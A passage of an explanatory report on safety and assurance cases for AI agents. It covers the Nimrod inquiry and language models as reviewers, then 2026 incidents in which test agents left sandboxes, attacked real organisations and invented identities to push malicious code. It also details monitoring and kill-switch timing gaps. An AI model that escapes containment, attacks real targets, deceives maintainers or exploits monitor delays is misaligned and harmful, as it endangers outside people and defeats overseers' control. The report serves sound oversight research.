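- In 3,000 runs of 100 scenarios, the testers found no harmful change.

The first two claims hold only while their assumptions do. The third describes past tests and sets no limit on how many harmful changes will pass review in live use. A manager who approves the agent accepts the loss from those changes without knowing its size, and the case should record who accepted it and why. A more cautious manager could begin with a few hundred tasks and have two people review every change.

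### How frontier AI cases depart from established practice

Developers of the most capable AI models borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that these developers left out much of what makes it useful there. In those industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, and argue that it is safe because they can't find problems with it. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step among many.

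The second criticism is about which harms count as hazards. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known source of harm, such as a badly specified goal, would count as a hazard only if its expected damage reached that threshold. They also find errors in developers' argument diagrams. One published template places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient.

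They propose starting with a list of hazards. Developers should remove each hazard if they can, and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe. Under a principle in British regulation, they may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Developers record the remaining risk in a hazard log, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept it. Their example, written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), covers two hazardous events: a model that deceptively appears to share its developers' aims, and a model with dangerous knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the argument covers development, deployment and monitoring after deployment.

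Much of this advice suits the coding agent. The company's strongest evidence comes from design decisions, such as keeping the password out of the virtual machine, and a hazard log might have listed the nightly job before anyone ran a test. The log would also cover the agent's retirement, since an account that keeps its rights after the agent is gone is a hazard.

The advice is harder to apply to the language model. The company can't see how the developer trained it, and even the developer can't calculate from the training how the model will behave. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on such systems. The evidence in their example is published research on methods in general, so the example shows where evidence should go in an assurance case, but not that any particular model is safe.

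### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod aircraft

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may notice evidence for it more readily than problems. The best-known example is the safety case for Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the inquiry that followed, called the safety case "a lamentable job". According to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, it took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and missed the main dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

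In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", in which safety cases were long, obscure and written without vital input from the people who operated the aircraft. His review had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. A new name would do little anyway if the same people kept arguing for the same conclusion.

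The inquiry concerned one badly made safety case, so it doesn't show that safety cases make systems less safe in general. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. In December 2009 Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

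Greenblatt, one of the researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack, makes a similar objection to safety cases for AI. He argues that they are bad for people's thinking, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the complaint about neglected evidence, but the people collecting the evidence may still favour one conclusion.

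The usual remedy is to have independent people challenge the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends including people from outside the developer whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a second team write a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. This is easier than writing the original case, because one strong objection is enough to defeat the claim.

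The Nimrod case failed even though it had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. The challengers of the coding agent's case therefore need more than independence. They need access to the system, enough time and a specific assignment, such as showing how a vulnerability record could leak. That assignment would give them good reason to search the repository's history. The company can also leave a known flaw in the draft to see whether the challengers find it.

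### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing a case takes a lot of work. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They asked four language models from 2024 and 2025 to review four cases, including one for an infusion pump that delivers pain medication. The models judged whether each argument was understandable, correctly drawn, sufficiently complete and open to defeaters. The researchers used three styles of instruction and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

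Agreement between the models' scores was close to chance, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the findings were still useful. For example, DeepSeek-R1 identified an unsupported claim about preventing overdoses in the infusion pump's case. But Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that two goals with the same label in that case both lacked evidence, when only one did. All four models sometimes missed goals that had nothing beneath them, which a simple program could find with certainty.

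These results don't show how many real flaws a model would miss. The four cases had no list of known flaws, so one of the researchers rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was. Newer models may well do better, but without such a list nobody would know by how much. Some criticisms were also wrong because the models hadn't received the documents the cases cited. A fairer test would supply those documents, plant several kinds of flaws in a case and count how many the model finds.

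In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) investigated whether the enthusiasm for these uses had any scientific basis. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, proposes that engineers should have to justify using AI for now, but expects that they will one day have to justify not using it.

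Using a model to suggest flaws in an assurance case is easier to justify than using it to approve the case. A false suggestion wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas a false approval could let a flaw through. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses models to look for defeaters. Dykstra adds that two models with the same prompts, tools, data and organisational incentives aren't independent. If the coding agent's own model reviews the case, it may overlook the mistakes it makes as an agent.

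### What a change does to the case

Even a flawless assurance case applies to only one deployment. If the company changes the model, the test results and the experiments on the agent's dispositions are out of date, and isolation needs to be reassessed. If the company grants a new permission, the claims about secrets and approval need to be reviewed, and so do the tests, because the agent now has a new option.

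Dykstra argues that assurance cases traditionally assumed a fairly stable system and changes that people managed at their own pace, whereas the parts of an agent can change quickly and the agent may alter some of them itself. He sets six conditions for holding people to account for a system that nobody fully understands:

- The scope and the assumptions are explicit.
- People can inspect the evidence independently of the agent or tool that made the claim.
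- Someone is responsible for each claim and decision.
- The remaining unknowns are visible.
- The people who receive the information can act on it.
- Someone keeps the understanding up to date as the system changes.

The coding agent's case can meet the first four conditions on the day of approval if it names an owner for each claim and includes the ledger's unaddressed requirements. Whether it meets the fifth depends on the reviewers. If they have only the agent's summary and an approval button, they become what Dykstra calls a "liability sink", people who absorb the responsibility without being able to judge the change. The sixth condition is the hardest to meet because a case can become false even if nobody edits it.

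Dykstra proposes two measures of whether these arrangements work. Evidence linkage is whether each claim behind an action links to evidence that people can inspect, to stated assumptions and to a responsible person. An auditor could trace the claims behind one of the coding agent's pull requests. If 11 of the 12 claims have all three links but the person responsible for the twelfth has left the company, the auditor has found a gap. This measure doesn't assess the quality of the evidence. Invalidation latency is how long it takes to recognise that earlier understanding no longer applies. Auditors can measure it by deliberately changing a prompt, a software dependency or a tool's permissions and timing the response.

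### One tool update, traced through the case

Suppose the supplier of the coding agent's code-search tool releases a new version. The old version searched the agent's filtered copy of the repository. The new one sends each query to an internal company server, which searches an index of the full repository. The tool's name and description stay the same.

| Claim or evidence | After the update | Reason |
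|---|---|---|
| No run discloses the store's password | Survives if a check finds no problem | The proxy still keeps the password outside the virtual machine, but someone must confirm that the index doesn't contain it |
| No run discloses a listed vulnerability record | Lapses immediately | The agent can now find the records and quote them in a public pull request |
| No change reaches production without approval | Survives | The tool can only read, and the approval rule and the release jobs don't use its results |
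| No harmful change in 3,000 test runs | Remains true of the old deployment only | The agent now receives different search results |
| Experiments with planted instructions | Need partial repetition | An attacker could plant text in parts of the repository that the agent couldn't read before |
| Reviewers' results on planted changes | Survive for now | The reviewers are the same, but the agent's changes may start to look different |

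The company can quickly restore the lapsed claim about the records by building the index from the filtered copy, but the tests take longer. If the agent never used code search in 600 of the 3,000 runs, those runs could have gone the same way with the new tool. They still help set an upper limit on how often the agent does harm without searching, but they provide no evidence about tasks in which it searches.

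The longer the invalidation latency, the more damage the update can do. The agent handles about 27 tasks a day. If the tool updates itself on Monday and an automatic version comparison raises an alarm on Tuesday, about 27 tasks will have run with access to the records. If nobody notices until a review three months later, about 2,500 will have. Dykstra recommends reducing an agent's authority when the evidence about it weakens, so the alarm could also make new pull requests private until someone has checked the claims.

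Requiring approval before any update takes effect would prevent most such surprises, but not changes that a supplier makes on its own servers. The company also needs a list of which claims depend on which tools, so that when the alarm signals a change, it can tell which claims are affected. Dykstra regards detecting affected claims as an unsolved problem, but for a case this small, a person can maintain the list by hand.

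### Operating records as continuing evidence

Once the agent is in use, its records show how it handles real bug reports, which the 100 test scenarios did not represent. These records can therefore help with one of the unresolved defeaters. However, a harmful change that passes review is one that the reviewers didn't notice, so a year without a known incident could mean that there were no harmful changes, or that nobody has found them yet.

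The company can have a separate team examine a random sample of accepted changes in depth. If the team examines 300 and finds nothing harmful, the company can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of accepted changes are harmful, assuming that the team misses nothing. Updates make a much lower limit hard to reach. If the deployment changes every month, only about 830 tasks belong to each version, and even a perfect examination of all of them that found nothing harmful would give a limit of 0.36%. To combine results from several months, the company has to argue that the updates during that period did not affect the kind of harm in question.

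Records are much more useful for refuting an assumption than for establishing a low failure rate, because a single entry can refute an assumption. For example, one successful upload in the proxy's log refutes the assumption that the proxy allows only downloads. A production version without a named approver refutes the approval claim, and a program can check for such versions after every release.

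## How developers and public institutes combined the evidence in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test left their sandbox and reached Hugging Face's systems. This showed that an agent's actions during a test can extend beyond the test environment. Testers often rely on containment when they switch off safeguards to see the worst a model can do. Anthropic and AISI soon reported incidents of their own. All three organisations stopped some of their work, and each had to decide what evidence would justify restarting it.

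### OpenAI's four layers

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI responded in August by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI named three safeguards that were meant to reinforce each other: alignment, security measures and monitoring. Its policy statement of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

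The statement describes OpenAI's priorities at three stages of a model's use. During research, OpenAI's main concern is to contain the model in a sandbox. When its staff start using the model, it shifts its emphasis to testing the model's alignment and watching its behaviour closely. When customers get access, OpenAI has to protect against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

OpenAI shifts its emphasis between safeguards as a model's access widens. A model in training needs only the materials for its exercises, so OpenAI can cut it off from almost everything else. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company now isolates such models with restricted sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries. When staff use a model, they can give it wider access to the internet, the company's chat service, its code and its internal infrastructure. Blocking all of this access would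 prevent the model from doing its work, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring to stop it from bypassing restrictions or sending data to the wrong place.

Isolation also suits this stage because a model changes throughout its training, so test results about its dispositions soon go out of date.

This arrangement depends most on alignment where the model has the most access, yet alignment is the hardest of the four layers to establish. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider internal use. Such an evaluation consists largely of behavioural tests, and OpenAI's researchers had found that its models behave differently in tests and in real use. The evaluation is a sensible precondition for wider use, but it can't replace the restrictions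 that the company relaxes afterwards.

### Training without the internet

OpenAI tightened the first stage again after 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

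InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that OpenAI will train its advanced models without internet access. The models instead use a large indexed collection of stored web pages and simulated online environments. Before adopting the policy, OpenAI told groups of agents to try to escape from their restricted environment, and the agents found a series of vulnerabilities. The company now trains models only if it can prevent unauthorised internet access at any moment. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

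Isolation on this scale is burdensome. An OpenAI security engineer, writing anonymously, pointed out that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the benefit would justify the burden on a company acting alone. He argued that disconnecting whole data centres would in effect require research teams to move into them. OpenAI's policy avoids the worst of these difficulties by disconnecting the models while keeping copies of the resources they need.

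The policy also limits the evidence, because training a model without access to the live internet produces no record of how it behaves there. Unless OpenAI runs a separate trial, the first such record will come from internal use, when the model already has access to the company's code.

### How fast a monitor has to be

OpenAI first uses probes to check a model's activations for suspicious patterns. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool calls, and investigating agents read the full transcript to decide whether a person should step in. In August, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

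Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the expanded system, it raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The article also reports that in the September incident, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

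The September result is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran the replay and could have tuned the monitor to notice it. In September the monitor detected something new during a live run, after the sandbox had failed. Defence in depth is meant to work this way, but one success gives no useful estimate of how often the monitor would miss such an event.

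Somebody also has to stop the model after an alert. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that OpenAI introduced in November. Each research job has an ID number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the program running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitor or a researcher has ended the job, Control Room blocks the request, and the model produces no more output for that job. If Control Room breaks down, no request goes through.

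This is close to the reference monitor of the 1970s. The check sits where the model produces its output, so it doesn't depend on research code that thousands of people keep changing. The Insider reports that OpenAI also looks continually for models running outside the system, which addresses the condition that every request must go through the check. The remaining gap is that a job can keep running for up to 35 seconds after losing its permission, because the program stores recent permissions to save time.

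Those 35 seconds are a small part of the total delay. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. That would have been soon enough in July, when the breach took more than a day, but far too late to stop a password leak, which can happen in a single request.

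The research process may also keep running after it loses access to the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A program that an agent had already launched might continue too, and only the sandbox would limit what it did.

### What a safety case for training should contain

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, developers should be required to document in a structured way why it is safe to do so. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

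The proposal covers technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express lists its main recommendations, and each addresses a recognisable weakness in the evidence:

| Recommendation | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Don't reward models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and penalise attempts | Training can teach a model to seek a high score by any means |
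| Track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block progress | Passes in recognised tests may not carry over to real work |
| Hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automatic graders | A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write what graders like, which makes the reasoning less useful to monitors |
| Attack the sandbox with versions of the model saved during training | Failed attacks by a weaker model say little about a stronger one |
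| Attack every service the model can touch, including the stored web pages | A permitted service may allow more than its designers intended |
| Keep transcripts in storage that allows no later changes | Someone could alter the record, on purpose or by accident |
| Alert a person on call and pause the affected run automatically | A person may react too late |

The first recommendation is especially relevant to the July incident if METR was right that the agents were mainly trying to understand their scorer. The second is harder to carry out, because a model could stay below the threshold by recognising tests without saying so.

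The guidelines are also a list of good practices, not yet an argument for a specific claim such as "no model in this run can change anything on an outside system". They apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for internal use and another for release.

By November, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to link to an approved safety case. The link lets people trace a running job to the reasoning that permits it, which is part of what Dykstra means by evidence linkage, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was still working towards safety cases, so an approved one may not meet the standard of a safety case for a nuclear plant.

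### How OpenAI decides that the remaining risk is acceptable

OpenAI already had a procedure for deployment decisions, set out in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI sorts models into tiers according to what they could do in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It first runs automated tests with thresholds set in advance, then considers further evidence, such as attacks by human experts and tests by outsiders. It makes the final decision about a tier by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI adds safeguards or does not deploy the model.

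Two rules make OpenAI's judgement more cautious. It treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, because better tools or prompts may bring out more. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule this out. Both rules require evidence before a model is judged incapable. They don't specify how to weigh a good sandbox against doubtful alignment tests, so two careful assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

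OpenAI's exploratory tiers for loss of control also imply a limit on what some evidence can support. One sign of tier 2 is that a model can insert hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review. A reviewer's approval of the coding agent's pull request would then be much weaker evidence that the change is harmless. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether the model is evading human control, so a safety case that depends on monitoring should lapse before a model reaches that tier.

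The framework has a place for such a condition. OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and lists defeaters, which are foreseeable circumstances in which that justification might no longer hold. The list is most useful if someone regularly checks whether any of those circumstances have occurred.

### What Anthropic found in its old test runs

Anthropic responded to the summer's events by reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). It found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the open internet from an environment that should have been sealed and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The environment belonged to Irregular, an outside testing firm.

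The Indian Express reports that Anthropic blamed faulty configuration and paused the evaluations while it added safeguards. The prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude had some reason to suppose that the systems it found were part of the exercise. On this account, the test environment failed to block internet access and the prompt was false, so the remedy is to repair the environment.

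That explanation covers how the incidents began, but not everything that followed. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached real production systems and continued to attack.
- Mythos 5 noticed that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and never returned to the question.
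- The newest, an internal research prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Mythos 5 mistook a real attack for a test. An argument that an agent will spare real targets must therefore show that the agent can recognise a real target and that it will then stop. Mythos 5's mistake casts doubt on the first claim, and Opus 4.7's behaviour refutes the second for its own deployment. The prototype's behaviour is encouraging, but a single incident can't establish that newer models are more restrained.

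The low rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs, about one in 47,000, may also make the agent look safer than it is. An agent can attack an outside organisation only if it has a way out of its environment, and most of the environments may have been properly sealed. If so, the count mainly measures how often the boundary failed. To judge the agent, an assessor needs the share of runs with an open route in which the agent attacked. Littlewood and Rushby's bound requires the same kind of figure when an agent can exploit a flaw in its guard.

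### What AISI changed before it resumed testing

AISI's incident suggests how large that share can be, because its agents had internet access from the start. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and that in ten runs (8.2%) the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Almost all of this behaviour came from Mythos 5. The rate comes from a single challenge and isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's count, since the tasks differed and AISI counted attempts as well as successful break-ins.

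In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer prevented the harm by refusing the code. The maintainer was not part of the experiment, and test plans should not rely on outsiders to stop an agent.

AISI stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox. Its staff had permitted internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, which was common practice. A check for configuration errors would therefore have found nothing wrong. AISI had described such a check in a case study published on 7 July, in which it used frontier models to look for errors in its own research platform. No requirement limited what an agent could do with the access it was meant to have.

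AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and set three conditions for resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) names them:

- tighter controls on internet access
- monitoring of evaluations in real time
- a reassessment of how it designs the evaluations and their environments

On 1 October AISI reported that it had made these changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this as the first phase of the work.

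The timing shows that AISI considered the three conditions sufficient for testing to resume. At the time of its first report, it was still unsure when the agents had understood that their actions were real. On 23 October, three weeks after announcing that testing could resume, it published its investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. The conditions concern access, monitoring and test design, so AISI could meet them without first explaining the model's behaviour. This order is reasonable for an organisation that has to test dangerous models to find out whether they can be trusted.

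Pausing tests also has a downside, because a public institute can't warn anyone about new models during the pause. AISI didn't claim that the remaining risk was negligible. It resumed most of the work but not all of it, which suggests that it judged the evaluations separately instead of waiting for one verdict on all of them.

### Assumptions, dependence and numbers compared

All three organisations became more explicit about their assumptions after those assumptions had failed. AISI was clearest about the limits of its results, because it said which safeguards were off and that the public couldn't buy the models in that form. OpenAI went furthest in turning assumptions into checkable conditions, such as the rule that training stops if the company can't prevent internet access. Anthropic tested an assumption by reviewing a large body of existing records, which takes fewer resources than new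 experiments and could have been done earlier.

None of the three quantified the dependence between its pieces of evidence, at least in these accounts, but each had reason to worry about it. Irregular had also tested OpenAI's models, and a faulty configuration in its environment let them reach the internet as well. GPT-5.6 Sol then exploited a real website that, according to OpenAI, it mistook for part of the simulation. Two competing developers had relied on the same outside firm, so their test results shared a source of error, and a reader who saw clean results from both would have counted them as two independent pieces of evidence.

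OpenAI reduced some dependence by removing shared services that might be vulnerable and putting the stop mechanism outside the research code. Its monitor is still a language model judging another, and language models' errors tend to coincide. The activation probes may help because they use information other than the transcript. In AISI's incident, the security team first noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems, a sign that didn't depend on what the agents wrote about their own actions.

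The published numbers are mostly counts and delays:

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (OpenAI) | Longest delay between a stop instruction and the end of output | How often nobody gives the instruction |
| 30 minutes (OpenAI) | Time to an alert in a replay of one known incident | Whether the monitor detects other kinds of incident |
| 15 minutes (OpenAI) | Time to an alert in one new incident | How many incidents the monitor misses |
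| 3 incidents in 141,006 runs (Anthropic) | How often a boundary failed and a model then broke into a real system | What the models do whenever a boundary fails |
| 10 of 122 runs (AISI) | Unsanctioned actions with internet access allowed, on one challenge | Behaviour on other tasks and with normal safeguards |

These figures help identify weak points, but multiplying them would not give the probability of a serious incident. The most valuable missing figure is the monitor's miss rate on planted incidents that its designers haven't seen. According to CIOL, OpenAI also hasn't published independent tests of Control Room under different conditions or the number of false alarms that led to a stop.

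Outsiders checked some parts of the evidence. METR and Redwood Research examined the July transcripts, and a tester from METR worked inside Anthropic. AISI reported in July that its specialists had been attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. This comes closest to an independent test of a safeguard, rather than a review of documents about it. AISI made its own changes with support from another government body, but a partner that helps build a safeguard is less likely than an outsider to notice what the builders overlooked.

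### What the law asks of auditors

So far, the rules deal more with what companies must publish than with what auditors must check. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For the act, it documents how the company manages catastrophic risks, and for the code, it serves as a public summary. By 9 September 2026, California's legislature had passed two further bills, which were on their way to the governor. According to Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence, transparency and accountability. OpenAI supports both but would prefer a federal requirement, with common standards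 for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Access may matter most, because even an independent auditor can't tell from a company's summary whether its network filter and monitor work as described.
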